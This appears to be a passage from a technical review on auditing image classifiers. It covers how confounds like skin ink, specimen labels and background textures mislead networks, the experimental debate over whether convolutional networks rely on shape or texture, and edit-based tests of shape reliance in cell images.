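Bom and colleagues call this a consistency check, which is fair. If the unlabeled galaxies had shown no separation, that would have been a reason to doubt the network's classes for them.

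However, the check is weak evidence about what the network uses. As with NeuriteNet, a measurement that differs between the labelled classes will correlate with the output of any accurate network, including one that sorted galaxies by colour. This network could have used colour, because its input combined images taken through three colour filters, and the galaxies it called early-type were redder than those it called spirals, as astronomers would expect.

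The ambiguous group is more interesting because the measurements and the network disagree about it. The network divided these galaxies into two fairly distinct groups, even though their concentration and entropy largely overlapped. Bom and colleagues checked the galaxies in images from a deeper survey and found that those the network called spirals generally had clear arms, even when the arms were barely visible in the images the network had received. The network may therefore have detected faint arms that the two measurements do not capture. Poor agreement with the measurements would have been the wrong reason to distrust the network here. The network also missed some arms, since some of the galaxies it called early-type showed hints of them in the deeper images.

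Before measuring concentration and entropy, Bom and colleagues used software to replace bright neighbouring stars with artificial background noise. They gave the network the original images, because it might have learned to recognise the traces that this cleaning leaves. This avoided one confound, but the network's images included neighbouring stars that the measurements excluded.

### Cues that no outline records

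Confounds can also lie outside the object. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a melanoma network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink on the skin. They also cropped the photographs to remove the ink.

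| Images | Melanomas detected (sensitivity) | Benign moles correctly cleared (specificity) | Benign moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink caused the network to flag 41 more benign moles. Because the researchers changed the marking but not the moles, this is direct evidence that the network relies on the marking. They suggest that the network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma from training images in which ink appeared mostly beside melanomas.

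Shape descriptors cannot detect this effect. The mole has the same outline in both photographs, so a surrogate fitted to its circularity, elongation and solidity would predict the same score for both. In a hospital's ordinary records, the ink could even make the descriptors look more successful. If surgeons mark mostly irregular moles, irregularity will correlate with the ink, and part of the ink's effect on the scores will look like an effect of the outline.

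Measures based on order can also miss the effect of ink. AUC fell by only 0.047 while specificity fell by 38 percentage points, because the ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas. If it had raised every score by the same amount, average decision ordering on the marked lesions would have been identical with and without ink. An auditor should therefore check the decisions at the network's working threshold as well as the ordering.

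Cropping raised specificity above its value for the images without ink, so removing the ink cannot be the whole explanation. The crop also removed other skin and changed how large the lesion appeared in the frame. The keyhole crops have the same problem because they also change several things at once.

Ink has a location, and the saliency maps in this test did point to the markings, but other cues are spread over the whole photograph. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by DeGrave and colleagues, who examined five dermatology classifiers using artificially altered images and dermatologists' judgement. The classifiers used patterns of pigment in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but they also used the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A change in colour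 balance affects every pixel but would not change any measurement of the lesion's outline.

A network trained on museum photographs may also rely on the specimens' labels. Hollister (2025), *Computer Vision and Explainable AI for Morphological Interpretation*, the doctoral thesis that contains the limpet study, includes a heat map from work on butterflies and moths in which the highlighted area falls on the labels instead of the insect. A label can identify a species or a collector quite reliably, but it doesn't help the network classify photographs taken in the field.

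#### Images with no cells in them

A network can sometimes classify an image without using the object at all. In *Interpretable Tile-Based Classification of Paclitaxel Exposure*, Fletcher, Scott and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise which of three doses of paclitaxel, a cancer drug, a dish of rat brain tumour cells had received, if any. The drug stops cells from dividing and eventually kills them, which changes their appearance, so cell shape is an obvious clue.

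The researchers cut each of 438 microscope images into 42 tiles, classified each tile separately and combined the results into one answer per image. This method classified 97% of the test images correctly, compared with 75% for an earlier method that used whole images. However, the network also classified many tiles with no visible cells correctly and with high confidence. Even in tiles that contained cells, two kinds of saliency map rarely highlighted the cells and mostly marked fine textures in the background. The maps looked much the same when the network received whole images, so the tiling had not caused the problem.

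The tiling may still have encouraged the network to use cues other than cell shape. Every tile takes the dose label of the image it came from, so training rewards the network for predicting the dose even from empty tiles, which have no cells to measure.

Fletcher and colleagues think the network probably uses textures around the cells that vary with the dose. The drug might cause these textures, for example by leaving debris from dying cells, or they might come from the dish or the microscope settings. The accuracy figure cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers assigned images to the training and test sets at random. If each dose had its own dish, images from that dish would appear in both sets, and a scratch or tint in it would identify the dose in the test too. The researchers warn that the network could fail with different dishes, optics or lighting, or in another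 laboratory. Testing it on images from dishes not used in training would show how serious this problem is.

A shape audit of this network could easily look successful even if the network didn't rely on cell shape. If the drug changes the cells' shape, their circularity will correlate with the outputs of any network this accurate. The audit would also have to leave out the empty tiles, which have no cells to measure but are the clearest evidence that the network can work without cell shape.

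The remedy is to keep the empty tiles and record how accurately the network classifies them. When every image contains an object, the auditor can cover it and see whether the network still gets the class right. Researchers did this with the crop and weed photographs, where background patches were enough for a correct answer. The cover should be a rectangle or disc of the same size in every image. If it follows the mask exactly, the edge of the blank area will still show the object's outline, which the network may be able to use.

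## Do convolutional networks respond to outline or to texture?

Training does not favour outline over texture, so researchers have to find out by experiment which one a network uses. Most of these experiments use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories of animals and objects. The results matter for audits because many medical and biological networks are ImageNet networks that researchers have retrained on their own images.

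### Scrambled and jagged silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, showed black silhouettes to VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network. The correct category was among its five most probable answers for 20 of 40 silhouettes, far better than chance, so the network could use something about the outline. Its mistakes suggest that it relied more on the kind of edges than on the overall form. For a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, its top answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but are not shaped like a bear.

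The researchers then altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. In one version they cut up the object and rearranged the parts, which kept most of the edges but destroyed the overall form. In the other they kept the overall form and gave the boundary a sawtooth edge. The correct category stayed in the top five for five of the six rearranged silhouettes, and for the sixth, a shirt, the network returned "sweatshirt". The correct category was not in the top five for any of the jagged silhouettes, and its average rank was 96th. People did much better on the jagged objects, naming 92% of them after a one-second view, compared with 23% of the rearranged ones.

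Baker and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks use short stretches of edge and the angles between neighbouring stretches, but not the whole outline. They add that these networks may generally be unable to access aspect ratio (elongation).

This conclusion rests on only six silhouettes and one network. Rearranging the parts did lower the correct category's probability, which was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes. The sawtooth edges were also unlike anything in the training photographs, so the network may have failed partly because they were unfamiliar. The network's answers for the jagged shapes often included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, which suggests that the teeth activated filters that respond to curly fur.

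### Images with conflicting cues

Silhouettes look very different from photographs, and networks often fail on unfamiliar kinds of image whatever cue they use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. One of their images has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories, using only originals that all four of their networks classified correctly.

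Each answer could match the shape, the texture or neither. The researchers reported the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that can only combine evidence from small patches. One limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct ImageNet category in its top five for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore do much of the ImageNet task without using anything as large as an outline. The researchers also repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. On the repainted photographs, the small-patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%, while an ordinary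 ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%. That training raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

The design of ResNet-50 therefore does not force it to use texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) tested this more directly by training networks to classify ambiguous images by either shape or texture. In one set, each image showed a large letter (the shape) built from small copies of another letter (the texture), so both tasks used the same 26 forms at different scales. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

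Shape bias also depends on how researchers prepare the training images. ImageNet training usually uses a random crop of each photograph, which often cuts off part of the object's outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Using larger random crops, distorting the colours, adding blur and noise and training for longer raised it to 62.2%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

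Random cropping during training can also change an object's elongation. Each crop is between 0.75 and 1.33 times as wide as it is high, and the software then resizes it to a square. This can stretch a round object to an elongation of 1.33, or make an object with that elongation round. Small differences in elongation therefore become an unreliable clue, so an auditor should find out how the training images were cropped.

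Hermann and colleagues also found that a probe could extract more shape information from a network's later layers than its answers reflected.

### What the shape bias leaves out

Cue conflict became the standard test, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to how it works:

- The texture pictures carry colour and pieces of outline as well as texture. An image of a boat repainted with a "chair texture", for example, contains recognisable parts of chairs.
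- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills much more of the image than the outline does. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all positions, which gives the texture an advantage.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

They also argue that images whose outline and texture conflict show which cue a network follows, but not how much it depends on either cue in an ordinary photograph, where the two agree.

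Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise how shape bias is scored. A network that gives the shape answer for 8% of images and the texture answer for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gives them for 80% and 20%, although it recognises both cues ten times as often. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture. Hermann and colleagues published the separate figures, and their result holds up because shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of images while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

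Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 categories, but the test considers only a few of them. Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, shape answers averaged 4% with the full list and 20% with the short one, while texture answers averaged 21% and 30%. A shape bias calculated from these averages would be 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one, for the same networks and images.

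Many of the images are also hard to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues had noted this, and Kim and colleagues measured it with 88 volunteers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the volunteers' agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Kim and colleagues also found that networks that did well on the shape half of the test tended to do well on edge drawings, but not on silhouettes. A high shape bias is therefore poor evidence that a network responds to the outline as a whole.

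The replacement test uses ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The images present each cue as purely as possible. The score for an image is 1 divided by the rank of the correct category among all the network's answers, so second place scores 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

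The new figure of 0.49 depends on the choice of categories. If Kim and colleagues had picked ten textures that were harder to recognise, the preference for texture would have been lower. The figure therefore shows that the network can use either cue when that cue is clear, but not that it gives the two equal weight in a photograph that contains both.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid, with tiles about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the overall outline but leaves large parts intact. A 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the parts, destroying what they call "local shape". They weakened texture with a filter that smooths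 surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey.

The study used 800 photographs in 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose its category from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
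|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP (a transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. The pattern also held in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet categories when they tested each separately, with the 6 × 6 shuffle doing more damage than the smoothing. The categories that depended least on local shape included corn, zebras and stone walls, which have distinctive surface patterns.

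The 3 × 3 column is the most informative for shape descriptors. Shuffling nine large tiles destroys an object's overall outline, so its elongation and solidity no longer have meaningful values. Yet the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy, and ConvNeXt V2 kept 95%. People kept nearly all of their accuracy, which shows that a large part of an object is often enough to identify it among these 16 categories.

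The size of the 6 × 6 effect is less certain. The researchers counted an answer as correct only when its probability exceeded 0.5, which made the loss larger. When they took the most probable answer instead, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 36% rather than 28%. Shuffling also creates new straight edges where the tiles meet, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these edges alone could disturb a network. They add that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, so newer networks may do better partly because they have seen such changes in training.

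#### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks on images from other fields and repeated the removals. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than the networks in the other two fields, probably because categories such as farmland and housing look like repeated patterns from above. Removing colour also reduced their performance.

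The medical networks, trained on tissue slides, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays, depended more on colour. Removing it greatly reduced accuracy for most of them, though not for the chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy moderately for tissue slides and blood cells, and only a little for retinas and skin lesions. The retina and skin lesion results are hard to interpret because those networks had not learned the task well. Their accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 44% for retinas and 54% for skin lesions, so it had little room to fall.

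An auditor cannot assume that a network for blood cells uses the same cues as an ImageNet network. The audit also needs to measure colour.

### Matching the damage

The loss of accuracy after an alteration depends on how much the network uses a cue and how much of that cue the alteration destroys. Burgert and colleagues found that, on average, their 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the original edge structure, while their smoothing filter left 52% of the fine texture, so the two alterations may simply have differed in strength.

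Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that these percentages cannot be compared at all. Moving a photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers the edge measures, yet the picture still shows the same object. They propose comparing alterations that make the categories equally hard to tell apart. Their Semantic Degradation Index estimates this without using the networks under test:

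1. Resize each photograph to 128 × 128 pixels. Treat the whole image, its four quarters and its sixteen sixteenths as 21 regions.
2. In each region and colour channel, apply a wavelet transform, a fixed formula that measures how strongly the brightness varies at different scales and in different directions.
3. Compress each photograph's measurements into at most 512 numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible.
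4. Find the directions, at most 15, along which the 16 categories are furthest apart relative to the spread within each category.
5. Calculate *J*, the scatter between the categories divided by the scatter within them, for the unaltered photographs.
6. Put the altered photographs through the same steps, without refitting anything, and calculate *J* again.

index = 1 − *J*(altered) ÷ *J*(unaltered)

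If *J* is 4 for the original photographs and 3 after blurring, the index is 0.25. A distortion that also reduces *J* to 3 counts as equally damaging, so the two can be compared fairly.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture by blurring the images. To weaken shape, they used a smooth distortion that bends the image as if it were printed on rubber, instead of shuffling, which leaves seams and mixes objects with their backgrounds. They applied the blur and the distortion at many strengths and compared the results wherever the index values overlapped. All five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

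The matching changed the result for one network, EfficientNet. At a single representative setting of each alteration, it kept 75.5% of its accuracy under blur and 72.7% under distortion, which would suggest reliance on shape. At equal values of the index, it too lost more from blur than from distortion.

#### How far to trust the index

The conclusion depends on the hand-made wavelet measurements. If they understate the damage done by blur, the index will pair each distortion with a blur that is too strong, and any network will seem to rely on texture. Jiang and colleagues say their conclusions depend on this choice of features, and on the alterations, networks and photographs they used. They found broadly similar trends with three other measures of how separate the categories are, but that does not test the choice of wavelets.

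The index also has a statistical weakness, because the researchers fitted the directions in step 4 to the same 800 photographs for which they calculated *J*. With 512 numbers per photograph, such a fit would find separation even in pure noise, giving a *J* of nearly 2 for the photographs used in the fit but only about 0.02 for new ones. The index may therefore partly measure how far an alteration has moved a photograph from its original position, whether or not the category has become harder to recognise. Fitting the directions to half the photographs and calculating both values of *J* on the other half would avoid this.

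Comparing the network with people does not settle the question. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, people lost 23.7% of their accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle and 2.1% under the smoothing, while the ResNet-50 with basic training lost 72.4% and 20.5%. The network looks unusually dependent on shape if we subtract the human losses from its own, because the difference is 49 percentage points under the shuffle and 18 under the smoothing. It looks unusually dependent on texture if we divide instead, because its loss was about three times the human loss under the shuffle and about ten times under the smoothing.

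#### Where the two results agree

The two studies also separate shape from texture differently. Blur removes fine edges along with fine texture. By one measure of edge preservation, Jiang and colleagues' blur kept 57% of the original structure, whereas Burgert and colleagues' edge-preserving filter kept 86%. Distortion bends the outline but leaves many short edges recognisable, while shuffling small tiles breaks up the edges. A network that relied on fine detail, including short edges, and tolerated large changes in overall form would show the accuracy losses that each study reports. This would also explain Baker and colleagues' results with silhouettes. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but it fits the evidence better than a simple preference for either shape or texture.

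There appears to be no published reply to Jiang and colleagues, and researchers still use cue conflict. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) reports a texture bias of 55.1% for a ResNet-50 on its own set of cue-conflict images, rising to 70.3% when the outline belonged to an unfamiliar kind of object. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses both cue-conflict and shuffling tests, which is better practice because they can give different results.

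### Elongation, circularity and local edges

Elongation and circularity both summarise a whole outline, but they respond differently to the changes in these experiments. If a researcher cuts a 3:1 rectangle into three squares and rearranges them as an L, the elongation falls from 3 to 1.46 and the solidity falls from 1 to 0.86. The circularity stays at 0.589 because the area and perimeter don't change. A network that adds up responses to short edges would also give the two shapes similar scores, because they have the same total length of straight edge.

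Giving a disc a fine sawtooth edge, with teeth that slope at 45 degrees, leaves its elongation at 1 but increases its perimeter by a factor of √2, so its circularity falls to 0.5. The sawtooth edge resembles the change that ruined recognition in VGG-19.

| Change | Elongation | Circularity | Effect of a similar change on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle rearranged into an L | 3 → 1.46 | 0.589 → 0.589 | 5 of 6 silhouettes still recognised |
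| Disc given a sawtooth edge | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.5 | None of 6 recognised |

A network like VGG-19 might ignore elongation but react strongly to roughness. Its scores could then follow circularity, which is calculated from area and perimeter. Both are sums over small parts of the image, so a convolutional network can add them up without representing the whole outline.

Local edges can also make a network appear to rely on elongation, with tip curvature as the confound, as grain was in the earlier examples. The tip of a smooth 3:1 ellipse curves about five times as sharply as a circle of the same area. If a network's score rose with the number of sharply curved tips, it would correlate with elongation in any collection of smooth oval cells. The same network might give a low score to a 3:1 rod with rounded ends, because those ends curve only about twice as sharply as a circle of the rod's area.

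Studies of which parts of an image networks rely on also point to small features. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) uses an adjustable closed curve to locate the parts of a photograph that matter most to a network. For a great white shark, these were the teeth and the dorsal fin.

Blood vessels are a harder test because they are long and thin. In *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026) trained networks to mark vessels in microscope images and photographs of the retina. The networks typically used only about 20 pixels of context around each point, and brightness mattered more than texture. Networks given only the vessels' contours or centre lines could not reliably recover the full vessels. However, a network can mark a pixel as vessel without measuring the vessel's length, so one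 trained to classify whole cells might use more context.

An auditor should therefore measure local as well as global properties of the outline. *Learning the Geometry of Data* (2026), a review of methods for analysing shape, makes the same distinction. It notes that global measurements are easy to interpret and hold up well when the segmentation is imperfect, but cannot tell a smooth sphere from a rough one. Local measurements include curvature and roughness. Roughness, which can be measured as the distance between an outline and a smoothed version of itself, separates ragged cells from stretched ones. However, local measurements are more vulnerable to errors in the mask.

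The ImageNet experiments cannot show what a particular cell network relies on. Fine detail is enough to recognise most photographs in ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Training a network to separate round cells from elongated ones directly rewards it for using elongation, and Hermann and colleagues' experiments with letters show that convolutional networks can learn large-scale form when the labels demand it. The auditor therefore needs to run shuffling, smoothing and distortion tests on that network, with images of the cells it classifies.

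### Shape and texture in sickle cells

Elongation would have helped the network that Xu and colleagues trained on red blood cells, because its categories included discs, ovals, elongated cells and sickles. The researchers pasted each cell onto a plain background of fixed size without stretching it, and made extra training images only by mirroring the cells and rotating them by multiples of 90 degrees. These steps preserve elongation, unlike the crops used in ImageNet training. The roughly 7,000 images came from only about 1,200 cells, each in six versions.

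The network classified 87.5% of the images correctly into eight categories. It did worst on ovals, which it confused with discs and elongated cells. Ovals fall between the other two in elongation, so a network that relied on elongation would make these mistakes. A network that relied on the curvature of the tips would make them too. People assigned the training labels by eye, so inconsistent labels near the category boundaries could also cause them.

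Xu and colleagues used their shape measurements, including circularity and a measure of ellipticity, to describe the classes, and did not compare them with the network's scores. A later study of sickling, *A framework of computer vision-enhanced microfluidic approach for automated assessment*, also pairs a convolutional network with shape factors. It plots the correlations among seven of these factors, including circularity, elongation and convexity, for sickled and non-sickled cells. The plot helps an auditor see which descriptors are redundant, but it doesn't involve the network either.

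The most useful evidence about what the network relies on comes from Xu and colleagues' test on deoxygenated cells. When a sickle cell loses oxygen, the haemoglobin inside it forms fibres. The cells they studied were already permanently sickled, so their overall shape changed little, but their edges became rougher and the texture inside them changed. The researchers added 81 such cells to the collection as a new category and retrained the network. It found 93.8% of the deoxygenated cells, but only 60.0% of the cells it put in this category belonged there. The researchers' explanation is that deoxygenated cells without a clear change inside look much like oxygenated ones.

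The network could often tell a cell before oxygen loss from the same cell afterward, even when its elongation had barely changed. An audit based on elongation would therefore miss what the network was relying on. An audit based on circularity would do slightly better, because circularity falls as the edge roughens, but it would attribute to the outline any part of the decision that came from the interior.

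Xu and colleagues conclude that both the pattern inside the cell and its contour play a significant role in the classification. Their oxygen test only partly supports this, because the edge and the interior changed together and the network might have used either one alone. The result also depends on the labels, since a network trained only to separate discs from sickles would have needed the interior texture less.

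Photographs of the same cell before and after deoxygenation would allow a better audit than a table of separate cells. For each pair, the auditor could record the change in the network's score alongside changes in elongation, edge roughness and interior texture. Cells whose edges roughened while their interiors stayed the same, or the reverse, would be especially informative. If the collection contained too few of either kind, the auditor would have to make them by editing the images.

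## How can shape be tested on its own?

If a collection lacks the combinations of outline and texture needed to separate the two, a bigger collection of the same kind won't help. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, using images of three handwritten digits whose ink hue tracked their size. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out ones. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. Labels based on hue differed from the shape-based ones equally often, which suggests that the networks were relying on hue.

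Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a limit for a simple class of causal models. Suppose two explanations fit every observed image but predict different outcomes for 26% of the possible edits. Any method that learns only from observed images will, in the worst case, be wrong about at least 13% of the edits on average, however many images it has.

Their remedy is to choose edits on which the remaining explanations disagree, discard the explanations that the results contradict, and stop when no permitted edit can distinguish those left. This took 13.6 edits per image on average. The resulting guarantee holds only if the original list included the true explanation. In a test where a network bypassed something that every listed explanation depended on, the guarantees could fail without warning. Running 20 extra random edits exposed 69% of the false guarantees. An auditor who considers only outline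 and texture runs the same risk if the network uses the background.

### Two outlines and two textures

The simplest edit-based test is a two-way design, combining two outlines with two textures to make four images of the same cell. To change the outline, the auditor removes the cell, draws a new outline of equal area and fills it with the cell's own texture at the original scale. To change the texture, the auditor keeps the outline and fills it with texture from another cell, adjusted to match the original interior's average brightness.

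Stretching a round cell with a radius of 20 pixels to 3:1 at constant area multiplies its length by √3 and divides its width by √3, which gives half-axes of 34.6 and 11.5 pixels. The table uses the ideal values for elongation and circularity. The grain figures and the scores from three imaginary networks are invented.

| Image | Elongation | Circularity | Grain | Network that uses grain | Network that uses outline | Network that needs both |
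|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, smooth | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Round, grainy | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Long, smooth | 3 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Long, grainy | 3 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If a collection contains only round, smooth cells and long, grainy ones, all three networks give identical scores, and elongation correlates perfectly with them.

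For the network that uses grain, adding grain raises the score by 0.80 whether the cell is round or three times as long as it is wide. Stretching the cell does not change the score with either texture. For this cell, the network relies on the texture and not on which of the two outlines the cell has. The score correlated with elongation in the collection because of the grain.

Before accepting that reading, the auditor should check three things:

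- The edits changed only what they were meant to change. The auditor segments all four images again and recomputes the descriptors. If the grainy round cell now has a measured elongation of 1.3, either the edit moved its edge or the segmentation follows texture.
- The score had room to move. A network often converts an unbounded number into a probability, and a rise from 4 to 6 in that number moves the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. The unbounded number is the better one to compare.
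- Other changes to the outline also have no effect. A network that ignores a smooth stretch may still respond to a ragged edge.

For the network that needs both properties, stretching the grainy cell raises the score by 0.80, but stretching the smooth cell doesn't change it. The design uses four images because an auditor who stretched only the smooth cell would wrongly conclude that outline is irrelevant.

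If stretching the outline into an ellipse changes the score, the auditor still doesn't know which descriptor is responsible, because stretching changes the elongation, the circularity and the curvature of the tips together. A disc with a suitably roughened edge can help, because it matches the ellipse's circularity but keeps an elongation of 1. If the ellipse raises the score and the rough disc doesn't, low circularity alone is not enough to explain the rise.

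Shape is much easier to change on its own in computer-generated scenes. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) used rendered 3D scenes in which a program can change the object's shape, the wall colour or the floor colour while holding everything else fixed. Networks learned to classify the object's shape from scenes where wall colour was correlated with the correct answer. Across 52 saved stages of training, the response to wall changes minus the response to shape changes had a correlation of 0.936 with how much accuracy fell when the wall colours were reversed. Changing one factor at a time therefore predicted a failure that would not have shown up on ordinary test images.

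For photographs, *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) describes an image generator with separate parts for shape, texture and background. Because each part receives its own category label, the generator can combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. The generator would suit an audit of a network's categories better than an audit of elongation, because a category label doesn't set elongation to a chosen value.

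### Drawn shapes as probes

Texture cannot influence a network that receives only masks, so an auditor can test such a network with drawn shapes. In *Comparative mapping of crawling-cell morphodynamics in deep learning-based feature space*, Imoto, Saito and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network on masks of three kinds of crawling cell: the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, HL-60 cells, which resemble a type of white blood cell, and keratocytes from fish scales. They scaled every mask to the same area and rotated it so that every cell moved in the same direction. The network classified 89.7% of the validation images correctly.

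Just before its final step, the network reduces each mask to three numbers, one for each kind of cell. Imoto and colleagues compressed these into two axes that kept 99.8% of the variation. High values on one axis mean "like a keratocyte", and high values on the other mean "like *Dictyostelium* and unlike HL-60".

They then gave the network ellipses of various elongations and 33 drawn shapes. The drawn shapes were 11 basic forms, including a circle, triangles, a rectangle, a pentagon and stars, each at aspect ratios of 1:2, 1:1 and 2:1. A supplementary test extended the ratios to 1:3 and 3:1.

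| Drawn shape | Where the network placed it |
|---|---|
| Circles and regular polygons | Low on both axes, as for HL-60 cells |
| Shapes stretched across the direction of movement | High on the keratocyte axis |
| Shapes stretched along the direction of movement | Higher on the *Dictyostelium* axis |
| Stars | Highest of all on the *Dictyostelium* axis |
| Irregular shapes with many corners | Towards the real *Dictyostelium* cells, away from the ellipses |

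This is good evidence that the network relies on the outline, because nothing else differed between the probes. It also shows a weakness in elongation as a descriptor. A 1:3 ellipse and a 3:1 ellipse both have an elongation of 3, yet the network placed them in different regions. An auditor who correlated the network's scores with elongation would mix the effects of the two shapes. Imoto and colleagues avoided this when they compared the network with hand-made features. They measured elongation along and across the direction of movement separately, and also included circularity. The network's two axes still separated the three kinds of cell better than these features did, with an accuracy of about 93%.

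Scaling the masks turned cells that had spread out flat and other round cells into circles of the same size, so the network could not tell them apart. The experiment also does not show what a network trained on photographs of these cells would use, since that network could learn from the cells' interiors.

### Outlines that a network recognises

The work on *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* reverses the procedure. Instead of drawing a shape and recording the response, the researchers choose a response and search for an outline that produces it. They describe a closed curve by the formula

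*F*(*t*) = Σ *c*ₖ *e*^(i*kt*), with *k* running from −*K* to *K* and *t* from 0 to 2π

Each coefficient *c*ₖ is a complex number, and *F*(*t*) gives the position on the outline as *t* varies. The coefficient *c*₀ sets the centre, while *c*₁ and *c*₋₁ together draw an ellipse. Its half-axes are the sum and difference of |*c*₁| and |*c*₋₁|, so setting *c*₁ to 2 and *c*₋₁ to 1 gives a 3:1 ellipse. The other coefficients add lobes and finer detail, so a larger *K* allows a more intricate outline.

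To turn the curve into an image, the program calculates how many times the curve winds round each pixel. This number is 1 inside a simple outline and 0 outside, which produces a plain shape on a black background. Every step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in each coefficient would affect the network's score and adjust the coefficients to raise it. Two penalties discourage implausible outlines. One keeps the ellipse dominant over the detail, and the other limits the strength of any single detail.

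The researchers ran the search for all 1,000 ImageNet categories on seven networks, five of them convolutional. With *K* above 20, most of the networks gave the intended answer for over 96% of the categories. An outline for "ice bear" received a probability of 1.14% at *K* = 5 and 98.86% at *K* = 25. An outline for "golden retriever", a breed that differs from other dogs largely in its coat, received 81.52% at *K* = 25.

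These results show that an outline without any texture can be enough to produce a confident answer, but not that networks rely on outlines in ordinary photographs. At *K* = 25 the program uses the network's gradients to adjust 102 real numbers, so it may find outlines that no real animal has. The golden retriever's outline looks fairly abstract to people, although it includes details resembling ears and paws.

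The effect of *K* is more useful for an audit. An outline with *K* = 5 can already have any elongation, but the network became confident about the ice bear only when the outline had fine detail. This agrees with the evidence from scrambled and jagged silhouettes that ImageNet networks depend heavily on local edges.

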